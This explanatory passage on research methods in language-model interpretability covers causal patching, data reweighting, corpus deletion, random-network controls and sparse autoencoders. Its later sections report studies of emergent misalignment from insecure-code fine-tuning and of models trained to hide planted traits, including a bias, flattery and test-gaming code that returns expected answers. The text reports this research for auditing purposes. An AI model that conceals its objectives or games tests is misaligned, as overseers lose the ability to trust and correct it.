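Their experiments went beyond the theorem, because the maps also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and built the flexible maps from small reversible neural networks. With these maps, IIA on IOI reached 100% even for models with random weights. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint they tested, including earlier ones. With a linear map, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

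The theorem only shows that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. When they tested a learned map on names not in its training data, IIA was low. A defender of causal abstraction can therefore restrict the maps to linear ones and test them on new names, which is reasonable if there is independent evidence that the model stores the variable linearly. But even linear maps sometimes had higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights gives a baseline, much as random tags do for a probe.

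### A claim about Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known recent study of this kind is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They hypothesized that the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. The rival explanation is that it has learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

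The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features affected one another on this prompt. Features related to Texas appeared between those for Dallas and those that promote the word "Austin". Because this trace came from the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it in the real model.

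Suppressing the Texas features weakened the answer "Austin". When the researchers also inserted California features, taken from a similar prompt about a Californian city, the model answered "Sacramento". The second result is stronger evidence than the first, because many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, whereas the hypothesis predicted the specific word that replaced it. A model that relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin should have kept answering "Austin".

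The result does not rule out that the model also uses the direct association between Dallas and Austin. The researchers' diagram included that path beside the one through Texas, so the model seems to use both. Inserting California features shows that the model can get from them to Sacramento, but it does not by itself show how much the model relies on the route through Texas when nothing is inserted.

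Lindsey and colleagues limited their claims to the prompts they studied. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. The substitute model leaves part of the original model's activity unexplained and does not explain what determines which words attention draws on.

### Stating what an intervention has shown

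Several papers from 2026 recommend that researchers state what their interventions can and cannot establish. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify, for every claim, the causal quantity they are estimating, the interventions it covers, and the explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. The patching experiment on Mary and John could be reported like this.

| What to state | Invented example |
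|---|---|
| Causal quantity | The average share of the logit difference that the patch restores |
| Interventions covered | Replacing this head's whole state at the last word, between sentences of this form that differ only in who gives the object |
| Explanations not excluded | The head carries the recipient's name; the head carries the recipient's position in the sentence; other heads could restore the answer equally well |

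Listing the remaining explanations also suggests the next experiment. To test whether the head carries a name or a position, the researcher can take its state from "When John and Mary went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and patch it into the model's run on the altered sentence. The recipient is the second person mentioned in both sentences, but the recipients' names differ. The patch should push the answer towards "Mary" if the head carries a name, and the model should keep answering "John" if it carries a position.

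*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of richer intervention when several pathways could each produce the behaviour. If researchers still cannot tell some explanations apart, it recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

Joshi and colleagues also separate claims about averages from claims about single cases. Evidence that changing the activations makes refusals more common over a set of prompts does not show that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific request it answered.

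A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study had to judge the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result is better evidence of unclear wording than of false findings.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter rule for papers that make causal claims. Researchers should state in the abstract that the claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. In the main text, they should include a numbered list of assumptions, such as "patching does not activate unused pathways", with a test or a possible counterexample for each. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

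To show that the rule is needed, they audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score, such as how closely a circuit matched the model, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. Three did so in part. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were mainly about the failures of existing methods.

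Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. They added a study of 30 papers with two coders, who often disagreed about whether a paper had partly stated its assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26). The coders again recorded no paper as having a dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were very unlikely to show whether the main text had one.

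## Changing the training data to test where a behaviour comes from

Patching can show that an answer depends on a component, but not why training produced that component. To test where a behaviour comes from, researchers train models on two versions of the data that differ in one respect and compare how the models behave. In two such studies, described earlier, Sellam's group swapped gendered pronouns in BERT's training text, and Ravichander's group kept only sentence pairs in the past tense.

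The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. Removing sentences also reduces the amount of training text, so researchers either replace them with other sentences or train a comparison model on text with the same number of random sentences removed. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammatical rules, uses two corpora with the same number of tokens, only one of which contains sentences that reveal the correct rule. The training settings should also match, and ideally so should the starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers train several models on each version so that they don't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the data.

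### Correlations between words and labels

SNLI is an NLI dataset whose premises describe photographs. Among its training pairs that contain the word "nobody", 2,368 have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever a pair contained "nobody" would be right on more than 99% of these pairs, even though the word can appear in a pair with any label.

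Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested whether models pick up correlations between words and labels. They took the test items that contain a given word and split them into those with the word's usual label and those with any other label. A model that relies on the correlation should be more accurate on the first group. They used existing test items because a specially written test set would probably contain unnoticed correlations of its own.

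They checked the difference with a permutation test, which calculates how often a gap at least as large would arise if the model's correct answers fell at random among the items. In an invented example, ten test items contain "nobody". Six have the usual label and four do not. The model gets all six usual-label items right and one of the other four. Seven correct answers can fall among ten items in 120 ways, and only four of these include all six usual-label items:

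$$p = \frac{\binom{6}{6}\binom{4}{1}}{\binom{10}{7}} = \frac{4}{120} \approx 0.033.$$

In the real experiment, Serrano and colleagues chose the 50 words most strongly correlated with each label, leaving out very common words. They pooled all the test items that contained any of these words into two groups, those with a word's usual label and those with a different label. An item could belong to both groups. For example, a contradiction that contains both "nobody" and "favorite" has the usual label for "nobody" but not for "favorite", which usually goes with "neutral". Pooling let them run one test per model instead of one for each of about 150 words.

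They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, three times each on SNLI, QQP (detecting duplicate questions) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). Every p-value was below $10^{-16}$ on SNLI and QQP. On QNLI, they ranged from 0.006 to 0.053.

### Reweighting the data

These results left open whether the models had learned the correlations from the fine-tuning data or in pre-training. Serrano and colleagues therefore changed how much each fine-tuning item counted in the loss. They looked for weights that would make all labels equally common for every word:

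$$\frac{\text{total weight of items with the word and label } y}{\text{total weight of items with the word}} = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}.$$

If "nobody" were the only word to balance, contradictions would have to make up a third of the weight, so each of the 13 exceptions would have to count, on average, about 364 times as much as each contradiction. Balancing many words at once was harder, because changing one item's weight affects every word in it, and SNLI has 3,866 words that occur at least 100 times. No set of weights balanced them all. The table gives the remaining error, measured as the average distance between a label's share of the weight and its target. The last two columns give a similar measure for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words, which the method did not try to balance.

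| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Two-word sequences, before | Two-word sequences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

MNLI had little imbalance to begin with and the new weights made it worse, so Serrano and colleagues dropped it.

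They fine-tuned new RoBERTa models on the other three reweighted datasets. Overall accuracy changed by only about a point. The p-values rose, but they were still at most 0.000012 on SNLI and QQP. On QNLI they were between 0.26 and 0.76, which is not evidence of bias.

To rule out pre-training as the source, the team also trained smaller recurrent networks from scratch. The 2023 paper used one network for each dataset and weighting, and all were biased. For her dissertation, Serrano increased the number to three. Eight of the nine networks trained on reweighted data still favoured the usual labels, but the ninth, trained on QNLI, was significantly more accurate on the unusual ones. With only one run for each combination, the team could have missed this exception.

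Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models recovered the old bias from longer sequences of words, whose correlations with the labels had grown stronger. They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to make NLP models less biased.

### Whether the models still relied on the words

The models trained on reweighted data were still more accurate on usual-label items, but this may be because unusual-label items are harder, not because the models relied on the words. SNLI's premises come from photographs, which rarely show what anyone's favourite thing is, so a second sentence with "favorite" in it is nearly always neutral. Serrano and colleagues point out that the exceptions in the training data may be of poor quality. The exceptions in the test data may be too, and even an unbiased model would do worse on items that are confusing or wrongly labelled.

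The p-values also don't measure the size of the bias, so when they rise from $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-14}$, we can't tell whether reweighting removed a tenth of the bias or most of it. The QNLI results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Pre-training may have protected RoBERTa from the bias, but a more accurate model also makes fewer errors, so the test has less to detect.

The intervention reduced the average error on SNLI by only 30%, although the words used in the bias test often improved much more. It also made some items count far more than others. Serrano and colleagues note that giving more weight to sentences with unusual labels does not increase how many different ones the model sees. They considered evening out the variety as well, but this would mean deleting items whose label is usual for one word and unusual for another, or adding machine-written text with quirks of its own.

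The two-word explanation remains a hypothesis. The measure shows that sequences became more strongly correlated with labels, but it doesn't identify which labels. If a rare item gets a very large weight, the sequences in it may become associated with its unusual label, which would counteract the old bias. To test the explanation, researchers would need to check whether sequences containing the biased words predict the models' errors.

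Two further controls would help. New annotators could label the test items without seeing the original labels, which would show how much harder the unusual-label items are for people. The researchers could also train another set of models with the same weights shuffled among items that share a label, so that some items would still count far more than others but the weights would no longer balance the words. The accuracies below are invented.

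| | Usual-label items (%) | Unusual-label items (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 88 | 7 |
| Models trained with shuffled weights | 89 | 68 | 21 |
| Models trained with balanced weights | 90 | 76 | 14 |

If the difference in difficulty between items is about the same for models as for people, it explains seven points of each model's gap. Balancing the words would then have cut the rest of the gap from 14 points to 7. In a large test set both gaps would be highly significant, so readers given only the p-values would learn that the models remained biased, but not how much the gap had shrunk.

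### Removing a construction from the training text

Researchers can also test where an ability comes from by deleting the training examples that might have taught it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this for phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" precedes a plural noun. They found 2,448 of these phrases in a corpus of 100 million words and trained small language models with and without them. They repeated other text to keep the number of tokens the same, and averaged the results over three runs.

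A model passed a test item if it assigned a higher probability to the correct phrase than to each of four corrupted versions, after a correction for length and word frequency. One version had the adjective and the number in the wrong order, and the other three each lacked a word. Guessing would succeed $(1/2)^4 = 6.25\%$ of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction scored 47%. Direct examples therefore accounted for about 23 points, and the models had learned the rest from something else.

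Misra and Mahowald estimated that the search program had missed at most 300 of the phrases, and tested whether so few could matter. They replaced the phrases in the corpus with versions in an impossible word order, but only 300 of them, and the models' scores hardly changed. When they replaced all of the phrases with an impossible order such as "five beautiful a days", the models scored only 37% on that order, lower than the 47% that other models scored on the real construction without having seen it. Other parts of the corpus must therefore have helped the models learn the real construction.

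The researchers also removed related phrases to find out which parts of the training data mattered. Models trained without phrases like "a few days", or without sentences like "five miles is a long way", assigned the construction a lower probability. Removing many more sentences at random had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", another plausible source, made almost no difference.

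They also tested whether variety matters. Models learned the construction better from about 1,200 examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from a similar number of more repetitive examples. This bears on the reweighting experiment because it supports the suggestion that giving extra weight to a few sentences works less well than adding more kinds of sentences.

The models may have learned no general pattern and merely used familiar word combinations left in the corpus. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility about corpus-removal studies in general, citing an experiment in which Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text. Models learned how to use a word from direct examples, but not from indirect ones. On Misra and Mahowald's test, simple models that only count sequences of up to four words scored 0%. This rules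 out the simplest kind of leftover cue, but not combinations of words that are further apart.

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's preferences would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the direct examples and picked the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then deleted those sentences and retrained the model with the same starting weights, data order and settings. For comparison, they deleted random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

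Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss had a median of 12 points and ranged from 3 to 44. The influential sentences were also specific to their phenomenon. Deleting the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on a different one by only 0.3. Dai and colleagues measured these losses on test pairs that they had not used to choose the sentences. The largest losses were mostly on phenomena that the models had not learned well in the first place, so they may reflect fragile preferences more than secure grammatical knowledge.

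### Insecure code and its control datasets

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training, so researchers can change the fine-tuning data of much larger models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The fine-tuned models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis.

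The cause could have been fine-tuning on code of any kind, the insecure code itself, or the assistant harming users without telling them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help to separate these possibilities.

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's reply | Broadly harmful answers in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary programming task | Insecure code without a warning | Yes |
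| Secure | An ordinary programming task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The secure dataset has the same user requests as the insecure one, and it shows that training on code is not enough to cause the effect. The educational dataset is the cleverer control because it keeps the insecure dataset's replies and changes only what they imply about the assistant. Betley's group suggested that it did not cause the effect because the assistant's choice to write the code can be explained without assuming bad intentions.

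Dubiński and colleagues have since revised the finding about the educational data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it seven times, and the resulting models gave almost no harmful answers to the eight questions from the original study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When the questions came with text about preparing a class, which resembled the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were harmful. Models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with or without that text. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3% with the teaching text and 0.4% with a template that resembled a coding task.

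So a legitimate purpose largely confined the problem in GPT-4.1 to requests like those in training. The original control had seemed free of the problem because none of the questions resembled the training data. Mixing in harmless data had a similar result. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. When an instruction asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. A researcher who finds that a training dataset has no effect should therefore repeat the test with inputs that resemble that data.

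Replication on other models has been uneven. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to the effect. On the original eight questions, the insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00, while a dataset of incorrect financial advice produced 0.18. The insecure code did make discriminatory answers more common on a separate test. Each combination of model and dataset had only one run and one training recipe, so we can't tell whether these models resist the insecure code or whether the fine-tuning was too light.

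The training data are only part of the cause of a behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states before fine-tuning to partly predict how harmful its answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. The same dataset may therefore have different effects on models with different training histories.

### From small retrained models to large ones

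Domingues and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning varied much more between model families than between sizes within a family. On their scale, 0 means that fine-tuning caused no additional bad behaviour and 1 means the worst possible result. The Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion weights both scored 0.22, and the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion scored 0.24 and 0.20, so the smaller model in each family would have been a good guide to the larger one. Between families, scores ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3, which has 14 billion weights, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8 barely changed because their fine-tuning method altered attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Researchers who want to generalise from fine-tuning experiments should probably add another model family before adding a larger size.

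The effects of pre-training data are harder to test this way because hardly anyone can retrain a large model from scratch with a few thousand phrases removed. Misra and Mahowald tested two larger models on their construction. GPT-2 XL scored 78% and Llama-2-7B scored 83%. These scores show that larger models also handle the construction, but not that they learned it from phrases like "a few days", because both models had trained on far more text, which probably contained many direct examples.

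How far a small model's result applies to larger models depends on the claim. Misra and Mahowald call their result an existence proof, because it shows that a language model can learn the construction without seeing it. Results from larger models cannot change that. But it is much weaker evidence about what Llama-2 relied on.

Researchers can get some evidence about larger models by repeating the same deletion at several sizes. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with the relevant sentences and one without, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting a construction lowers accuracy by 20 points at 100 million tokens, 12 at a billion and 5 at five billion. It would be a mistake to expect a 20-point loss in a model trained on trillions. If the loss stayed at about 20 points at every size, the small models would be a better guide, though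 even the largest would have been trained on less than a hundredth as much text.

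## Checking the method on models whose workings are known

If a method such as probing, patching or retraining finds a mechanism in almost any network, finding one in a particular model is weak evidence about that model. Researchers therefore have to test the method on cases where they already know the answer. A sound method must find the mechanism in positive controls, where they know it is present, and must not find it in negative controls, where they know it is absent.

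An invented example shows why both positive and negative controls are necessary. Suppose researchers suspect 400 mechanisms, of which 100 exist. Their method finds 90 of the real ones, but it also reports 40% of the 300 that don't exist, which adds 120 false findings. More than half of its findings are then wrong, but a positive control would have measured only the 90% detection rate. If the method had reported only 5% of the nonexistent mechanisms, it would have added 15 false findings, and 86% of its findings would have been right.

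### A dead salmon and a random BERT

A famous negative control comes from brain research. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some places passed by chance.

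*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the internal states of the tokens in each sentence. They then reduced each layer's averages to a few summary numbers and tested whether each number correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, as we would expect by chance from so many tests. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to remain significant with it.

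They also trained a probe on the same states, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences with what they call nontrivial accuracy. This result is harder to dismiss as chance. A random network still turns "awful" into similar numbers each time, so the averages reflect which words a sentence contains, and the probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. The states therefore encode something about sentiment even though the network was never trained to compute it.

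The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | The chance correlations in the random BERT | More data and runs; correcting for many tests |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Describing a curved relation with a straight line | Reporting how much the explanation leaves out |
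| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | The XOR network with about 45,500 explanations | Richer interventions; reporting every explanation that remains |
| Mismatch: the measurement is not what the claim is about | Citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment | Comparing the model with random networks |

The random BERT involves both estimation error and a mismatch. According to the paper, the deeper problem is non-identifiability. Comparing a trained model with random networks does not solve this problem, because the trained model can differ clearly from every random one and still fit many incompatible explanations.

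### What each kind of random network rules out

A researcher can randomise different parts of the experiment, and each choice tests a different alternative explanation.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a better result on the trained model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The text and the network's architecture | That text and architecture alone produce the result |
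| All the weights except the word embeddings | Also what training stored about single words | That the result comes entirely from the embeddings |
| One block of layers | The rest of the trained network | That the result does not depend on what this block learned |
| The axes of one layer's states, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between states | That any other choice of axes would give the same result |
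| The labels | The trained network and its states | That the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels equally well |

Rotating the model's activations is a suitable test for claims about single neurons. A linear probe should score the same before and after the rotation, because it can rotate its own weights to match. Shuffled labels are similar to the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used to check whether a probe was memorising. Researchers can also run the method on a checkpoint from early in training to see whether the result depends on what the model learned later.

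To get a p-value, the researcher analyses $B$ random networks in exactly the same way as the trained one and counts how many score at least as high:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048, just under the 5% threshold. With 100, it is about 0.01. Many of these controls take little compute even for large models, since rotating a layer's states or shuffling labels requires no retraining.

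### Why beating chance is weaker than beating a random network

When researchers compare a probe with guessing, they use a baseline that has no information about the sentence. But even a network with random weights processes the sentence, so its states carry information about the words. The probe's improvement over guessing therefore reflects both what the model computed and what was already in the input.

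Comparing a model with randomly re-initialised copies of itself can change the conclusion. In a larger experiment with 1,000 IMDb sentences, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested sentiment probes on every layer of the ordinary pre-trained BERT. The probes all beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 re-initialised copies. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing could have reported that every layer of BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

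The results also don't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to confirm it. Averaging the states of all the tokens may also have removed information that depends on word order, such as what "not" applies to.

The result was more positive for parts of speech, which probes predicted better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. A further test used probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of a place from the states for its name. Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probes predicted, was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network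 the difference was far too large to be chance. So Pythia's layers add geographical information, but much of what the probes found was already in the trained embeddings. A control that also randomised the embeddings could not have separated their contribution from that of the layers.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders, which turn a layer's activations into a longer list of mostly inactive features, have performed poorly on negative controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomised versions of each model.

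Heap's group scored features from random and trained transformers with a common automatic method. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes the feature. It is then given texts with some words marked, and uses the description to judge whether the marks show where the feature is active. In many settings, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. But scores fell almost to chance when the group gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that the word had no consistent representation.

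The features themselves did differ. Many of those from random transformers were active on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on word $i$. It is 0 for a feature that is active on one word and 3 for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, where more features covered several related words. In the random ones it stayed low. A simple measure could therefore separate trained from random networks where the average description score could not.

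The similarity also varied across models. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small Pythia models than in large ones, and earlier studies had found clear differences for one-layer transformers and for models trained on chess. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned computation. They suggest that text already has the sparse structure that these autoencoders are designed to detect, because each passage uses only a few of the many possible words, and that random networks preserve or even strengthen this structure.

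Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder normally learns when each feature should be active and which direction in the activations the feature represents. In some versions they fixed one of these at random values. In another they let the directions change but kept them close to their random starting points.

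| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features track known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a largely random autoencoder can nearly match a trained one, these scores are not enough to show that the trained one has found the model's real features. But "random" is too strong a word for the version with movable directions, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models, a random direction starts out nearly at right angles to any given feature, and turning it by 37 degrees can raise its similarity to that feature from almost 0 to about 0.6. This leaves room for a good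 deal of learning, so the versions with completely fixed parts are the cleaner controls.

### Data and programs with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this data and counted how many of the true directions each recovered.

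In a version where some features were much more common than others, all four types rebuilt about 71% of the variation in the activations. The best type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. Rarity partly explains the misses, because the rarest features occurred only about once in 300,000 samples. But in another version, every feature occurred about once in 160 samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. The other three types recovered almost none but still rebuilt about 67% of the variation, so the rebuilding score did not reveal that they had failed.

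Real features may be easier or harder to find than these artificial ones, which were independent of one another, because real concepts such as "hospital" and "nurse" tend to occur together.

To check claims about circuits, researchers can use Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they know what each component does. For example, one of the compiled models that Shi and colleagues tested computes the share of x's so far. In a natural program for this, one component marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not, and an attention head averages the marks up to and including the current token. For the sequence "a x x b", the marks are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the averages are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. A method for finding circuits should return only these two components and the connections they need.

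The compiled circuits that passed the group's strict tests were an easy positive control, because a compiled circuit contains the entire program by design. A harder check would be to remove one step from the known circuit, or add a useless connection, and see whether the tests reject it.

Compiled networks are also tidier than trained ones because they contain only the steps of the program, with no backup heads. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, narrows this difference by training the networks to follow a specified circuit instead of writing their weights directly. But researchers still choose the mechanism, which may be simpler than one a network would develop by itself.

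### Models trained to hide a trait

Large models can serve as positive controls if researchers plant a trait in them and ask others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams of auditors looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and auditors who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test.

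In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 traits in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They planted each trait in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to their traits, which made 56 models in all. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

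| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Many prompts written by another model, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0 |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many opening words that the target must continue as its own reply | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from an existing automated audit | 30.9 |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3 |

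The honesty tool did harm partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with some exceptions. In one set of 16 runs, the agent found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation once with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoder's features.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool, so an audit tests a tool together with whoever uses it. One model wrote programs that merely returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder correctly showed features related to programming contests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the trait.

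A sound method must also avoid false findings, which these success rates don't measure because the agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. Two negative controls would help. In the first, the agent would audit unmodified models and be free to report that it had found nothing. In the second, another agent would make ten guesses without talking to the model. If it always included flattery, it would succeed on every model with that trait, and its average over all 56 models would show how much of the 35.5% came from guessing common faults.

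### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

The main objection to planted traits is that they may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A tool might detect these traces and still be bad at finding a trait that developed gradually during ordinary training.

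The study's own results support the objection. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their trait from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 traits, so the way researchers plant a trait can more than double the success rate. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confessing.

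Planted traits could also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers trained these models to hide them, and a model with an ordinary flaw would not have had that training. We can't tell which difference matters more without natural examples whose workings researchers know, and such examples are rare. In the meantime, a tool deserves little trust if it works on only one kind of planted model and somewhat more if it works on every kind. Researchers should report a tool's results for each kind separately, since an average would hide the failures.

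### Two gradient methods on three language models

Researchers also use positive controls to choose between methods. Serrano compared two ways of ranking the tokens in a text by how much they influenced the model's next token. Both use the gradient, which here measures how fast the probability of that next token changes when a number in an earlier token's embedding changes. If $x_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of token $i$ and $p$ is the probability, the two scores are

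$$\text{gradient size}_i = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{ik}}\right|, \qquad \text{gradient times input}_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

Gradient size and gradient times input can disagree sharply. Suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.3, 0.6). Its gradient size is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, but its gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

The controls were sentences in which only certain tokens contained the information needed to predict the next one. In "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the choice of "hasn't" over "haven't" depends on the singular subject, "a niece". A good method should rank one of these evidence tokens near the top. Serrano measured the share of preceding tokens she had to go through, in ranked order, before reaching one, so a lower share is better.

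The baseline is a random ordering of the tokens. If $n$ tokens include $k$ evidence tokens, the earliest evidence token comes at position $(n+1)/(k+1)$ on average. With seven tokens and one piece of evidence, this is position 4, or 57% of the way through. With 21 tokens and four pieces of evidence, it is position 4.4, or 21%. Scores on different kinds of sentences therefore mean little unless each is compared with its own random baseline.

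She tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo with 7 billion weights each, starting with sentences from BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs. These sentences are deliberately odd in meaning, so the models might process them differently from ordinary text. To measure how unusual they were, she used perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

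where $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Average perplexity on the BLiMP sentences was 176 for Llama, 946 for Mistral and 515 for OLMo.

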